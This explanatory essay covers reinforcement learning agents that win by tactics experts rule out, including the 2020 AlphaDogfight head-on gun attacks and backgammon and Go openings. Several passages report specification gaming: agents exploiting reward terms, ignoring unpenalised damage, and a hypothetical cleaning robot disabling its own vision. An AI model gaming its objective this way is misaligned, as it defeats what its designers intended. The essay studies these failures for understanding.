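# When learned policies win by tactics human experts treat as forbidden or unsafe

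## How a trained agent comes to use a tactic that experts rule out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical score. Such agents have beaten strong human players at board games, video games and simulated air combat, and some have won with moves that professionals avoid or prohibit. In the best-known case, reported by DARPA (2020), the research agency of the US Defense Department, an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in five straight simulated dogfights in August 2020. It relied heavily on head-on gun attacks that the Air Force's training rules exclude. Whether the experts were wrong or the agent cheated, if either, depends on how the agent came to use the move and why the experts had excluded it.

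### Learning from a score

A robot has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. This example comes from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), a paper on how to keep agents from doing incidental damage, but the numbers here are only for illustration. The direct route, through the vase, takes four moves, and a detour takes six. The designer gives the robot −1 for every move and +10 for arriving at B. These points make up the reward function, which alone defines the robot's goal.

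Training usually takes place in a simulator, a program that computes what happens next when an action is taken in a given situation. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, sets out the standard formal description, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, a reward for each such step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. In chess, a state is a position, an action is a move, and the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The agent learns a policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation.

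With no useful policy yet, the robot wanders on its first run, reaches B after perhaps fifteen moves and ends with a total of −5. The program then shifts its estimate of each choice the robot made towards the total that followed that choice. On the next run the robot mostly takes the moves with the highest estimates and occasionally tries something else. In one common recipe from *Learning to Play*, it takes the move with the highest estimate nine times in ten and a random other move the tenth time. The book compares the problem to that of a newcomer who knows one safe route to the supermarket but must try other streets to find out whether a shorter one exists. After enough runs the robot's estimates settle at about 6 points for going straight (10 − 4) and about 4 for the detour (10 − 6), so from then on it goes straight and breaks the vase.

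Random tries during training are important in leading an agent to forbidden tactics. The agent samples moves that a human beginner learns early not to consider, along with all the others, and keeps whatever scores.

If points arrive only at the end of a long task, learning can be very slow, so designers often use reward shaping, which adds reward terms to guide the agent along the way. These terms often come from expert advice, so some of a trained policy's tactics may come from people. The terms can also reward the wrong behavior. Suppose the designer adds 2 points for every move the robot spends in a doorway halfway to B. Each such move still costs 1, so the robot gains a point for every move it waits there, and over a long enough run it scores higher by never leaving. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this kind of failure formally. In the paper's main example,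 an agent that stays at the intermediate goal averages a twentieth of the final reward per step. An agent that goes on to the real goal then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average is lower.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Suppose two robots approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and each can press on or hold back. If one presses on while the other holds back, it gets +1 and the other gets −1. If both do the same thing, neither scores. The simulator has no collisions, so two robots that both press on pass through each other. Pressing on therefore scores one point more than holding back, whatever the opponent does. It gets +1 instead of 0 against a robot that holds back, and 0 instead of −1 against one that presses on. Agents that start out choosing at random soon learn to always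 press on.

Suppose each robot now loses 5 points in a crash. Against an opponent that presses on with probability p, pressing on scores 1 − 6p on average and holding back scores −p, so pressing on is better only if p is below 1/5. Against a copy that always presses on, pressing on now scores four points less than holding back.

### Why a missing cost has no effect

The crash and the vase influence training only if they affect the score, which can happen in two ways. The designer can add a penalty, a negative reward for unwanted behaviour, to the reward function. If the penalty for breaking a vase is 1 point, the direct route still earns 5 against the detour's 4, and the robot keeps breaking vases. If the penalty is 3 points, the direct route earns 3 and the robot takes the detour. Alternatively, the simulator can include a physical consequence. If the shards delay the robot by three moves,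 the direct route takes seven moves and earns 3, so the robot learns the detour even though the reward function contains nothing about vases. With neither the penalty nor the delay, the direct route earns 6, the same as if there were no vase.

The general reason lies in the quantity that training increases. For a policy π it is the expected total

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards on successive moves. This number depends on the policy, on the simulator, which fixes how likely each sequence of situations is, and on the reward function, which puts a value on each step. A cost that figures in neither the simulator nor the reward function does not occur anywhere in the expression. Two policies that differ only in that cost have the same J, and a better algorithm or more computing power will not separate them.

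Leaving something out of an agent's objective is sometimes harmless, as with a vase in a room the agent never enters. But Amodei, Olah and colleagues pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that an agent whose objective covers one aspect of its surroundings may cause major disruption elsewhere for "even a tiny advantage" at its task. They added that penalizing each kind of damage separately is awkward, because a room contains many things the agent could break, from the electrical sockets to the walls, and the designer would have to think of them all. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test of this problem modelled on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent earns its reward for reaching the goal, regardless of any irreversible damage along the way.

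*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that an agent can drive down what its objective omits, rather than merely ignore it. The theorem covers an agent whose objective rises with some of the attributes people value and omits the others. If the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because as long as any of it remains, the agent can give up a little to get a little more of an attribute the objective includes. This requires the attributes to compete for the same resources. Close air combat seems to fit that condition, since distance from the opponent is a safety margin and a pilot gives it up to get a closer shot.

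Safety margins are useful because things go wrong, so an agent has a reason to keep one only if its training takes mishaps into account. Cliff walking, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, illustrates this with two learning methods. Under both, the agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping over the edge. One method estimates the value of flawless play and settles on the shortest path, right along the edge. The other includes the agent's own random moves in its estimates and settles on a longer path further from the drop.

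### What a person brings along

A person using the same simulator starts with prior knowledge as well as a score. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such knowledge helps. Forty people finished a simple platform game in just under a minute without instructions. Another forty took more than twice as long when the graphics were disguised. A learning agent needed about four million inputs for either version. In one version of a larger game, with 120 players for each version, enemies and spikes looked like coins and ice cream, while the key and the door looked like spikes and enemies. The average number of deaths rose from 3.3 to 13.7. Players also took longer than they did when plain blocks replaced the objects (6.1 minutes against 4.3), presumably because their normally useful knowledge of what is dangerous kept them away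 from things they needed.

A fighter pilot's professional training adds to everyday knowledge. It teaches doctrine, the tactics the profession considers correct, and training rules, which apply in practice fights but not in combat. The pilot who lost to the AI in 2020, call sign Banger, argued in Aviation Week's *DARPA* that obeying those rules builds habits. He said he might not be comfortable steering into a position where he could hit something, and that the AI would exploit that.

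Laboratory work on habit makes his account plausible. Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026), in *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, had 33 people practise key presses in response to pictures over three days, with some pictures appearing three and a half times as often as others. The researchers then made one of the rewards worthless, so the practised key was no longer worth pressing. People lost more speed and accuracy when switching away from the responses they had practised most. Time pressure seems to matter. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, heavily trained participants leaned towards the old behaviour when they answered within about a second, but the effect had largely gone when they took two and a half to three seconds. *The evaluation of devaluation* reviews other experiments with the same pattern. These experiments tested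 key presses after a few days of practice, so they don't measure the effect in a cockpit after years of flying, but a pilot in a close dogfight has little time to overrule a habit.

The evidence on whether pilots feel more fear in real flight than in a simulator is mixed. Fuentes-García, Clemente-Suárez and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Real and Simulated Flights on Psychophysiological Response of Military Pilots*, had twelve Spanish Air Force pilots fly the same 45-minute mission in an F-5 jet and in a simulator. Their heart rates averaged 94 beats per minute in the air and 71 in the simulator, but G-forces and vibration could account for much of that gap. The pilots' scores for anxious thoughts beforehand were nearly identical, at 6.92 before the real flight and 7.00 before the simulated one. A later review, *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, reported higher anxiety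 of this kind in real flights than in matched simulator scenarios.

People can also be physically calmer without behaving more boldly. In *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021) sent a gym ball one metre across into the path of 41 drivers in a simulator, 28 of whom had already encountered it in a real car. The drivers showed stress reactions, including a rise of five heartbeats a minute, only in the real car. Yet braking was 20% more frequent in the simulator, even though the drivers knew the ball could not hurt anyone.

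In the doorway game, a person like this plays as though a crash carried a 5-point penalty, even though the simulator has no penalty for crashing. An agent that always keeps going will win the point every time against this person.

### Why experts rule a tactic out

Whether experts are right to avoid a tactic depends on why they rule it out, and they call tactics "forbidden" for at least four reasons.

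Experts may rule out a tactic because they think it is weak. For example, chess teachers warn beginners against bringing the queen out early because the opponent gains time by attacking it. Such a warning is a prediction about what wins, so a win by the tactic is direct evidence against it, provided that the simulator accurately models whatever the prediction depended on.

Experts may rule out a tactic because it endangers people or equipment. Pilots in training do not normally pass within 500 feet of each other. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the distance prevents accidents, and a pilot who destroys an opponent at very close range may fly into the debris. These reasons hold even if the close pass would often succeed, so winning with it in a simulator where debris does no harm does not answer them.

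Other tactics break a written rule or a custom, as when a racing driver gains a place by pushing a rival off the track. Nobody doubted that this works, so such a win shows at most how much advantage people give up by obeying the rule. If the rule is part of the contest, it is unclear whether breaking it to finish ahead counts as winning.

An agent may also find a tactic that no rule mentions because nobody imagined it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) describes a cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess and might therefore disable its own vision. A cleaning manual would not prohibit this. Winning with such a tactic exposes a gap in the instructions rather than refuting the experts, who had made no judgement about it. People still have to decide whether the tactic is ingenious or useless.

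Experts' reasons for ruling out a tactic can overlap. Training rules forbid a close head-on pass because it is dangerous. In combat the rule no longer applies, but the danger remains, and the risk may be worth taking. Anyone who defends a tactic because it won has to specify which of the experts' reasons the win addresses, and much of the disagreement about such cases arises because people don't.

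There are three competing views of these wins. On the first view, the agent has found a better tactic that experts had missed or dismissed. On the second, the tactic scored well because the simulator or the reward function left out its drawbacks. The win is then a case of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. On the third, the rule was part of the task, so an agent that wins by violating it has failed the task rather than performed it better than anyone else.

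## The 2020 simulated dogfights and the head-on gun attack

DARPA organised the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether a program could learn to fight another aircraft at close range. The trials led up to a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, which aimed to build pilots' trust in automation and to end with live flights of full-size aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' account, written by staff at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator, supplied practice opponents and ran the events.

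### The contest

DARPA picked eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSys Science, the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. Lockheed makes the F-16, while Heron had only about 30 employees. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the smallest firm had four. There was no prize money. Each team wrote only its agent, and APL provided everything else, including a simulated F-16 that ran much faster than real time.

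APL's practice opponents ranged from "Zombie", which flew straight and level like a cruise missile, to "AlphaMav0", which had learned entirely by self-play and stood in for an expert pilot. At the first trial, in November 2019, the teams' agents struggled to fly. By the second, in January 2020, they were doing things that looked to pilots "a lot like basic fighter maneuvers", DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, told Aviation Week. In May the agents fought each other in an online scrimmage, which the organisers had added when the pandemic delayed the final.

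The final event ran online from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the first day, the agents fought APL's opponents. On the second, every team met every other in matches of 20 fights, some starting from an attacking position and some from a defending one. The second day counted for 80% of the qualifying score, according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020). The best four teams advanced to a knockout on the third day, also in matches of 20 fights, but with neither aircraft starting at an advantage. Lockheed beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, Heron beat Aurora by 17 to 2, and Heron won the final against Lockheed by 16 to 4.

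DeMay and colleagues called Heron's "aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks" the key to its success. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) described how Heron's agent immediately turned towards its opponent, flew straight at it while firing, and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The agent destroyed other teams' and APL's aircraft 213 times and lost 16 times. Some fights ended after a single pass. GTRI, whose own agent had missed the top four, described the attack as hard to execute and not typical of fighter pilots.

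### How Heron trained its agent

Benjamin Bell, the lead developer of Heron's agent, Falco, told Aviation Week that Falco trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents. These agents had different rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Bell credited this variety for Falco's ability to beat every kind of opponent, including a human. Heron did not build in a model of where the other aircraft would go next, because Bell thought a bad model would have made Falco worse.

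Aviation Week reports that Falco trained on four billion or more examples, and also describes the training as "billions of dogfights" and the equivalent of 30 years in an F-16. These figures cannot all be right, since four billion dogfights in 30 years would last about a quarter of a second each. The examples were probably single control decisions. Falco made about ten decisions a second, so four billion would amount to nearly 13 years of continuous flying, more than fifty times the flight time of the pilot it later beat.

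The rate of ten decisions a second was a design choice. Bell believed that most competitors were sending commands 50 times a second, which made their aircraft twitch. In a live YouTube question-and-answer session reported by Aviation Today, he explained that with fewer chances to correct its aim, Falco had to find a path that would hold the opponent in its sights for the next three seconds. Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who commented on the broadcast, called the resulting aim "superhuman".

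### Two agents, two 5–0 wins

Banger, the pilot who faced Falco, had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course and had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. He flew with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset, and lost five fights in about ten minutes.

Fighter pilots learn to work their way behind an opponent into the "control zone", where they can answer any defensive move and stay in control. From there they have time for a steady shot, and the opponent cannot shoot back. According to DeMay and colleagues, Banger flew much as F-16 pilots learn to, while Falco won with quick kills at the merge, when two approaching aircraft meet and pass. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, US Navy squadron commander Colin Price counted 15 valid uses of the gun by Falco, an average of three per fight, and none by Banger.

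Banger changed his approach for the fifth fight. He used hard turns out of the plane of the attack to survive the first passes, then took the fight down to the minimum altitude, below which an aircraft would lose. This was sensible because Heron's agents had flown through that floor in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. But Heron had focused on fixing this fault before the final, and Falco stayed above the floor. After a long circling fight at nine times the force of gravity (9 g), Falco won again.

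Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0 but has had much less attention. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, including Javorsek, 2021) reported the result and described PHANG-MAN as one of four agents to win such a match. PHANG-MAN took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side, and exploited the pilot's mistakes whenever he gave up the control zone. Five fights are a small sample, but a second, more cautious agent also won, so Heron's result is unlikely to have been a fluke of one design.

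### The training rules

The U.S. Air Force's public rules against the head-on gun attack are mandatory in training flights. They appear in *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (AFI 11-214, 2020), which is dated six weeks before the final.

Paragraph 4.2.10.4 sets a minimum distance of 500 feet between aircraft in ordinary air-to-air manoeuvring, and a larger one in riskier conditions, such as 1,000 feet at night. Paragraph 4.2.10.8.2 requires a pilot to stop any gun attack at an aspect angle above 135 degrees, meaning within 45 degrees of the target's nose, once the target is within 9,000 feet. Aspect angle is measured from the target's tail, so 180 degrees is head-on. Aircraft approaching each other head-on must normally each clear to the right.

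These paragraphs belong to a set of rules on keeping aircraft apart, under which aircrew must also assume that an adversary does not see them and may manoeuvre unpredictably. When two pilots are aiming at each other, neither can count on the other to turn away, and they have little time. If each flies at 450 knots, they approach at about 1,520 feet per second. They would meet in just under six seconds from 9,000 feet and in a third of a second from 500 feet, which is presumably why the pilot has to give up the attack so far out. Debris from a destroyed target is another danger.

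Price's Navy training rules also prohibit forward gunshots, and he gave the risk of a mid-air collision as the reason. He also doubted that the shot would work well in combat. He called it a low-probability shot because a pilot would have about three seconds to judge the opponent's range, its plane of motion and how far ahead of it to aim, while avoiding a collision. Falco's results count against that prediction for a machine that can aim as well as Falco, at least in the simulator, but they do not address the risk of collision.

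The simulator enforced neither limit, and Javorsek said that both Banger's and Falco's aircraft "were violating routinely" the 500-foot and 135-degree limits. This is compatible with Banger's explanation that obeying the rules in training had left him with habits the AI could exploit. A pilot cannot easily keep 500 feet away from an opponent that flies straight at him, and he can pass close to it without holding his aim on it all the way in. Banger was talking about his discomfort with steering towards a possible collision and taking the high-aspect shot. Price similarly said that most pilots do not have the shot among their combat habits because they cannot practise it.

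Banger accepted the tactic itself, saying that in combat against a single adversary he would "love to have" an autonomous aircraft take that shot.

### What one head-on pass was worth

No simulated bullets flew in the contest. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone extending from its nose, at a distance of between 500 and 3,000 feet. Pope and colleagues give the cone an opening of 2 degrees, or 1 degree to either side of the centre line. It therefore reached about 52 feet to either side at its far end and only 9 feet at its near end. The damage per second at a distance of d feet was

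(3000 − d) / 2500 for d between 500 and 3,000, and zero otherwise.

The damage rate rises from zero at 3,000 feet to 1 per second at 500 feet. Each aircraft started with a health of 1.0 and lost when its health reached zero, through damage or by going below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. Pope and colleagues do not list a collision among the ways to lose. The formula also does not depend on direction, so a second on target from head-on did as much damage as a second from behind at the same distance.

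A simplified example shows what this scoring rewards. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at a constant 1,520 feet per second, and one of them aims perfectly from 3,000 feet until it breaks off at a distance of b feet. Adding up the damage over the pass gives

D = (3000 − b)² / (2 × 2500 × 1520).

D is 0.82 if the attacker continues to 500 feet and 0.64 if it breaks off at 800 feet. The attacker covers those last 300 feet in only a fifth of a second but does more than a fifth of the damage in that time. In a real fight the speeds would change, both aircraft would turn and neither would aim perfectly, so these numbers are only a guide.

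At this speed, even a perfect pass leaves the target with some health. A slower approach does more damage because the target spends longer in the cone. At 1,200 feet per second, continuing to 500 feet would do 1.04 of damage, enough to win, while breaking off at 800 feet would do only 0.81. If two agents with perfect aim met at that speed and one broke off at 800 feet without immediately escaping the other's cone, the one that continued would destroy its opponent and survive with about a fifth of its health.

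Pope and colleagues reported a similar pattern in the final. In most fights PHANG-MAN did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, and Heron's agent won with very little health left. Inside 800 feet PHANG-MAN tended to stop attacking and manoeuvre for a better position in the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking. PHANG-MAN's tactics suited a longer fight, and it usually gained a commanding position when it survived the first exchange.

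Pope and colleagues suspected that they had caused this by giving the aircraft ten times the normal health during training. In the example, a pass worth 0.82 would remove only 8% of a health of 10, and winning would take 13 such passes, so a good position for the next pass is worth more than the last 300 feet of this one. In the contest, a single pass could take most of the opponent's health. PHANG-MAN also had no information about its opponent's remaining health and no reward for finishing off an opponent, so it sometimes let a nearly beaten one go.

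Bell explained the result differently. He told Aviation Week that when the two agents were nose to nose, Lockheed's lost its aim for fractions of a second, during which only Heron's did damage. Lockheed's figures suggest that distance also mattered. PHANG-MAN scored 7% more shots than Heron's agent, but from further away, so each did less damage on average. However, those totals don't show which agent was on target more often at the closest ranges, where a brief slip would have mattered most, so both explanations may be partly right.

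Under the Air Force's training rules, the same pass would do no damage, because the pilot would have to stop the attack at 9,000 feet and the cone reached only 3,000. The 500-foot minimum alone would reduce the damage by much less. In training fights involving the F-22 or F-35, the rules require attackers to stop firing by 1,000 feet to stay outside that limit. In the simplified example, a pass broken off there would still do 0.53 of damage. The limit on angle is the main rule that keeps pilots from using this attack.

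### The rewards behind the head-on attack

Bell described the rewards in Heron's league only as varied, so Lockheed's account better explains how training can produce this tactic. PHANG-MAN consisted of three separately trained policies and a selector that chose between them ten times a second. The pursuit policy, which Lockheed called "control zone", was trained to get behind the opponent and stay there. Lockheed designed its reward with advice from retired fighter pilots. The other two policies, an "aggressive shooter" and a "conservative shooter", specialised in gun attacks. The table lists the terms in each reward.

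| Reward term | Pursuit policy | Both shooter policies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for being behind the opponent and pointing at it; penalty for the reverse | Yes | No |
| Penalty for pointing away from the opponent, wherever it is | No | Yes |
| Reward for closing in when pursuing; penalty for letting the range close when pursued | Yes | No |
| Reward for having the opponent in gun range and in the sights | Yes | Yes |
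| Penalty for being in the opponent's sights | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for flying too low | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for getting too close while pursuing | Yes | No |

Only the pursuit policy's reward favored a position behind the opponent. The shooters' rewards had no term for aspect angle, which Pope and colleagues call adverse angle, so a shot from the front earned as much as an equally good shot from behind. Lockheed intended this, at least for the aggressive shooter, which it encouraged to fire from head-on and from the side. It also started the shooters' training fights with one aircraft already in the other's gun zone, so the shooters practiced firing and evading fire but did little maneuvering into position.

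The aggressive shooter's reward, like the contest's own scoring, was higher for hits at close range. The conservative shooter's reward was the same for near and far hits, with a weight of 3 for having the opponent in its sights and −3 for being in the opponent's. Suppose two aircraft with this second reward approach each other head-on, each can either hold its aim or turn away, and turning away does not immediately take an aircraft out of the other's sights. If both hold, the 3 and the −3 cancel out. If only one holds, it gets 3 and the other gets −3. If both turn away, neither scores. These are the payoffs of the doorway game without crashes, multiplied by three, and holding is again the better choice whatever the opponent does. The penalty for pointing away from the opponent increases the advantage of holding.

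A penalty for closeness could have changed this, as the 5-point crash penalty did in the doorway game. Lockheed used one only in the pursuit policy, to stop the agent from overshooting an aircraft it was chasing, and it applied only over a range of angles suited to pursuit. Neither shooter was penalized for coming within 100 feet of an aircraft flying straight at it.

The selector's reward closely followed the contest's damage formula, with an added term for pointing at the opponent, so it gave the selector no incentive to keep the shooters from making head-on passes that scored well.

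The reward that came with APL's simulator also allowed for the head-on gun attack. It was the opponent's damage averaged over the full 300 seconds, so earlier damage counted for more, and it fell to zero if the agent's own aircraft was destroyed. Damage to the agent's aircraft did not lower the reward unless it was fatal. An agent trained on this reward alone would get the same reward for winning with 5% of its health left as for an equally quick win with no damage. It would therefore have good reason to trade damage head-on if it expected to win narrowly.

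DeMay and colleagues warned that reward shaping often encourages behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game". Lockheed's designers intended the head-on attacks, but not the caution at 800 feet that helped Heron beat them.

### The conditions of the fights

Javorsek told Fortune (2020) that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". Several concern the information available to the agents. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and rate of turn, with no sensor noise. Mock pointed out that a pilot never has such perfect information in real combat. APL designed Banger's display to give him matching information, including the opponent's distance and aspect. When the opponent left his field of view, an icon showed where it was, and the display flashed red when he was being hit. He still had to read all this and act on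 it by hand, and GTRI noted that fighter pilots do not usually train in the kind of virtual-reality cockpit he used.

The cone also made shooting simpler than with a real gun. A pilot normally has to aim ahead of a moving target and decide when to fire. In the contest, the aircraft only had to point at the target's current position, and damage followed automatically. Bell said this meant Heron didn't have to teach Falco when to pull the trigger, for which training data would have been very sparse.

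Banger did not have to endure the g-forces of real flight. Price wrote that at 9 g a pilot has to tense his legs and abdomen and control his breathing to avoid blacking out. Price once held 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge and took a nap when he got home. Banger could also watch the earlier fights and change his tactics between his own fights, but the contest rules did not allow the agents to learn during the event.

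Each fight was between two aircraft armed only with guns, and the F-16 model was unclassified and open-source. Neither aircraft had a safety bubble around it. The Air Force allows unrestricted manoeuvring in training only at 5,000 feet or more above the ground, so even the low circling in Banger's last fight would have broken the rules in a real practice flight.

"We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone," Javorsek said. The first AI-controlled dogfight in a real jet took place in September 2023, using the Air Force's experimental X-62A Vista, according to Fortune (2024).

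## The view that the agent has found a better tactic

Experts learn much of what to avoid from teachers and from one another. They rarely try a move they have learned to avoid, so a mistaken warning can last for decades. A program that learns by trial and error hasn't been taught to avoid the move, so it can expose the mistake. On this view, Falco's head-on attacks showed that pilots had rejected a strong tactic. The best evidence that experts make such mistakes comes from backgammon and Go, where people could check the programs' unusual moves afterwards.

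### Opening moves in backgammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board in opposite directions. Two or more checkers on the same space, or point, block the opponent. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker "hits" it and sends it back to the far end of the board.

In the 1980s most experts played three of the fifteen opening rolls, 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1, boldly. They used the 1 to "slot" their five-point, the most valuable point to hold early on, by putting a lone checker there. The opponent can hit that checker with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, and a hit sets the player back 20 spaces. If the opponent misses, the player can usually secure the point with a second checker on the next turn. The cautious alternative was to "split" the two rearmost checkers by moving one of them forward one space.

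*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that learned backgammon by self-play, starting from random moves. Its neural network estimated the likely outcome of each position. After every move, training shifted the previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. With only the raw board as input, the network reached a strong intermediate level in 200,000 games. To improve it further, Tesauro added inputs that encoded concepts from human experts, but TD-Gammon did not learn by copying human moves. A later version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

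TD-Gammon split with all three rolls. In 1992 Robertie published an article that included a "rollout" of the two plays. In a rollout, a computer finishes the game thousands of times from the position after each play, with different dice, and compares the average number of points won. Splitting won more points on average. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had almost disappeared from competition.

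However, TD-Gammon had played both sides in that rollout. If it played some kinds of position badly, the rollout would undervalue any move that led to them. Robertie (2006) recalled in *Mastering Backgammon* that some top players suspected this. Slotting leads more often to a "back game", in which a player who is far behind holds points in the opponent's home area and waits for a late hit, and the early programs played back games very badly. Woolsey (1995) gave the same warning in *Opening Rolls* when he summarised rollouts by TD-Gammon and two other programs.

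Other programs have since repeated the test. Keith (2006) used GNU Backgammon in *Backgammon Openings*, and eXtreme Gammon's *Opening in unlimited game (no Jacoby)* gives rollouts from 2011 and 2012. The table shows which play did better and by how many points per game, with an ordinary win worth one point. For the fourth roll, 5-2, the table compares the split with an older standard play instead of a slot.

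| Opening roll | Woolsey, three programs | Keith | eXtreme Gammon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | About equal | Slot by 0.004 | Slot by 0.008 |
| 4-1 | Split, clearly | Split by 0.009 | Split by 0.007 |
| 5-1 | Split, by a bit | Split by 0.009 | Split by 0.020 |
| 5-2 | Split, by a bit | Split by 0.006 | Split by 0.014 |

The sceptics were partly right. Robertie wrote that as programs got better at back games, the slot gained value with all three rolls and became the better play with 2-1. Splitting remained the better play with 4-1 and 5-1, although eXtreme Gammon's rollout gives only 80% confidence for 4-1. TD-Gammon therefore seems to have been right about two of the three rolls, where splitting is better by one or two hundredths of a point.

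Splitting was also older than Tesauro's account suggests. According to Robertie, it had been the accepted play with a 2-1 for at least a century and a half before the 1970s. Then a new generation of players, many of them from chess, brought in a bolder style and began to win. Others copied the slot with the rest of the style, and by the end of the decade a player could go a whole tournament without seeing anyone split with these rolls. The slot's reputation came from the success of the players who used it, and nobody had tested it separately.

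When the programs appeared, many players switched at once because they assumed the computer was right. Keith sampled about 2,500 openings for each roll from online games between 1994 and 2004, mostly by advanced players and experts. With a 2-1, 60% of them split, which came out slightly worse than the slot in later rollouts. People can evidently pick up errors from machines too, so when experts adopt a machine's tactic, that is only weak evidence that the tactic is good.

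The 5-2 roll is a clearer case of inherited error. Splitting with a 5-2 means moving a rear checker two spaces. In 1976 the backgammon author Phillip Martyn told readers never to do it because it was "too dangerous". An opponent who rolled double fives would hit both rear checkers and all but win the game. All sixteen experts Robertie surveyed in 1984 chose the other play. Yet the split came out ahead in every set of rollouts in the table. Double fives are as bad as Martyn feared, but they come up only once in 36 rolls, and rollouts include them at that frequency along with everything the split gains on the other 35.

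Nobody had noticed the advantage because it is small compared with the variation between games. The result of a single game typically varies by about 1.4 points either way, even before players double the stakes. To detect an advantage of 0.014 points from results alone, a player would need more than 70,000 games with each play. eXtreme Gammon's rollouts needed only a few thousand games because they subtract an estimate of each side's luck.

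Experts also missed some larger gains. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, made a play that three world-class commentators approved. In TD-Gammon's rollout, a different play scored nearly a tenth of a point higher, several times the margin in any of these openings.

### Two moves in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board. Territory is easiest to enclose near the edges, so players usually open on the third and fourth lines. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players conventionally advised against this because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the edge in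 exchange for less certain influence over the centre. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there.

AlphaGo won the game, but one win cannot show how much a single move contributed. The early 3-3 invasion is better evidence because it comes up in many games. Players often start by placing a stone in a corner, four lines from each edge. The opponent can invade underneath it, at the point three lines from each edge. The invader gets a small, safe territory in the corner, and the defender a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Teachers told students not to invade early, when the board is still mostly empty and the wall can be most useful.

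AlphaGo's 2017 versions invaded early anyway, and professionals soon took up the move. In the textbook sequence, the invader then played an exchange on the second line that strengthened the wall. The programs left this exchange out, so the wall had weaknesses they could attack later. The old warning may have been fair for the textbook sequence.

Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017 and said that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him and adds that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, then beat the version Ke had faced by 89 games to 11. This result fits the idea that human examples can hold a learner back.

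"Completely wrong" goes too far, though. AlphaZero, a related program, learned chess without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the activity inside its network, so the program had independently learned much of what people already taught. Human Go players were also moving towards the programs' style before the programs existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compared 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, and found that the players' moves matched the program's more and more often over time. The match rate then rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became public.

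### What people learned from the machines

If the programs' unusual moves were good, people who studied them should have improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested this with 5.8 million moves from professional Go games between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a strong Go program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move played and after the move KataGo would have chosen. They rated a move as better when the gap between the two estimates was smaller. They also identified the novel move in each game, which they defined as the first to produce a sequence never seen in earlier games.

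The quality of professionals' moves changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Familiar moves improved by 0.60 percentage points of winning probability and novel ones by 1.11. Before the programs, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse, so players lost little by experimenting. They also left known sequences earlier in the game.

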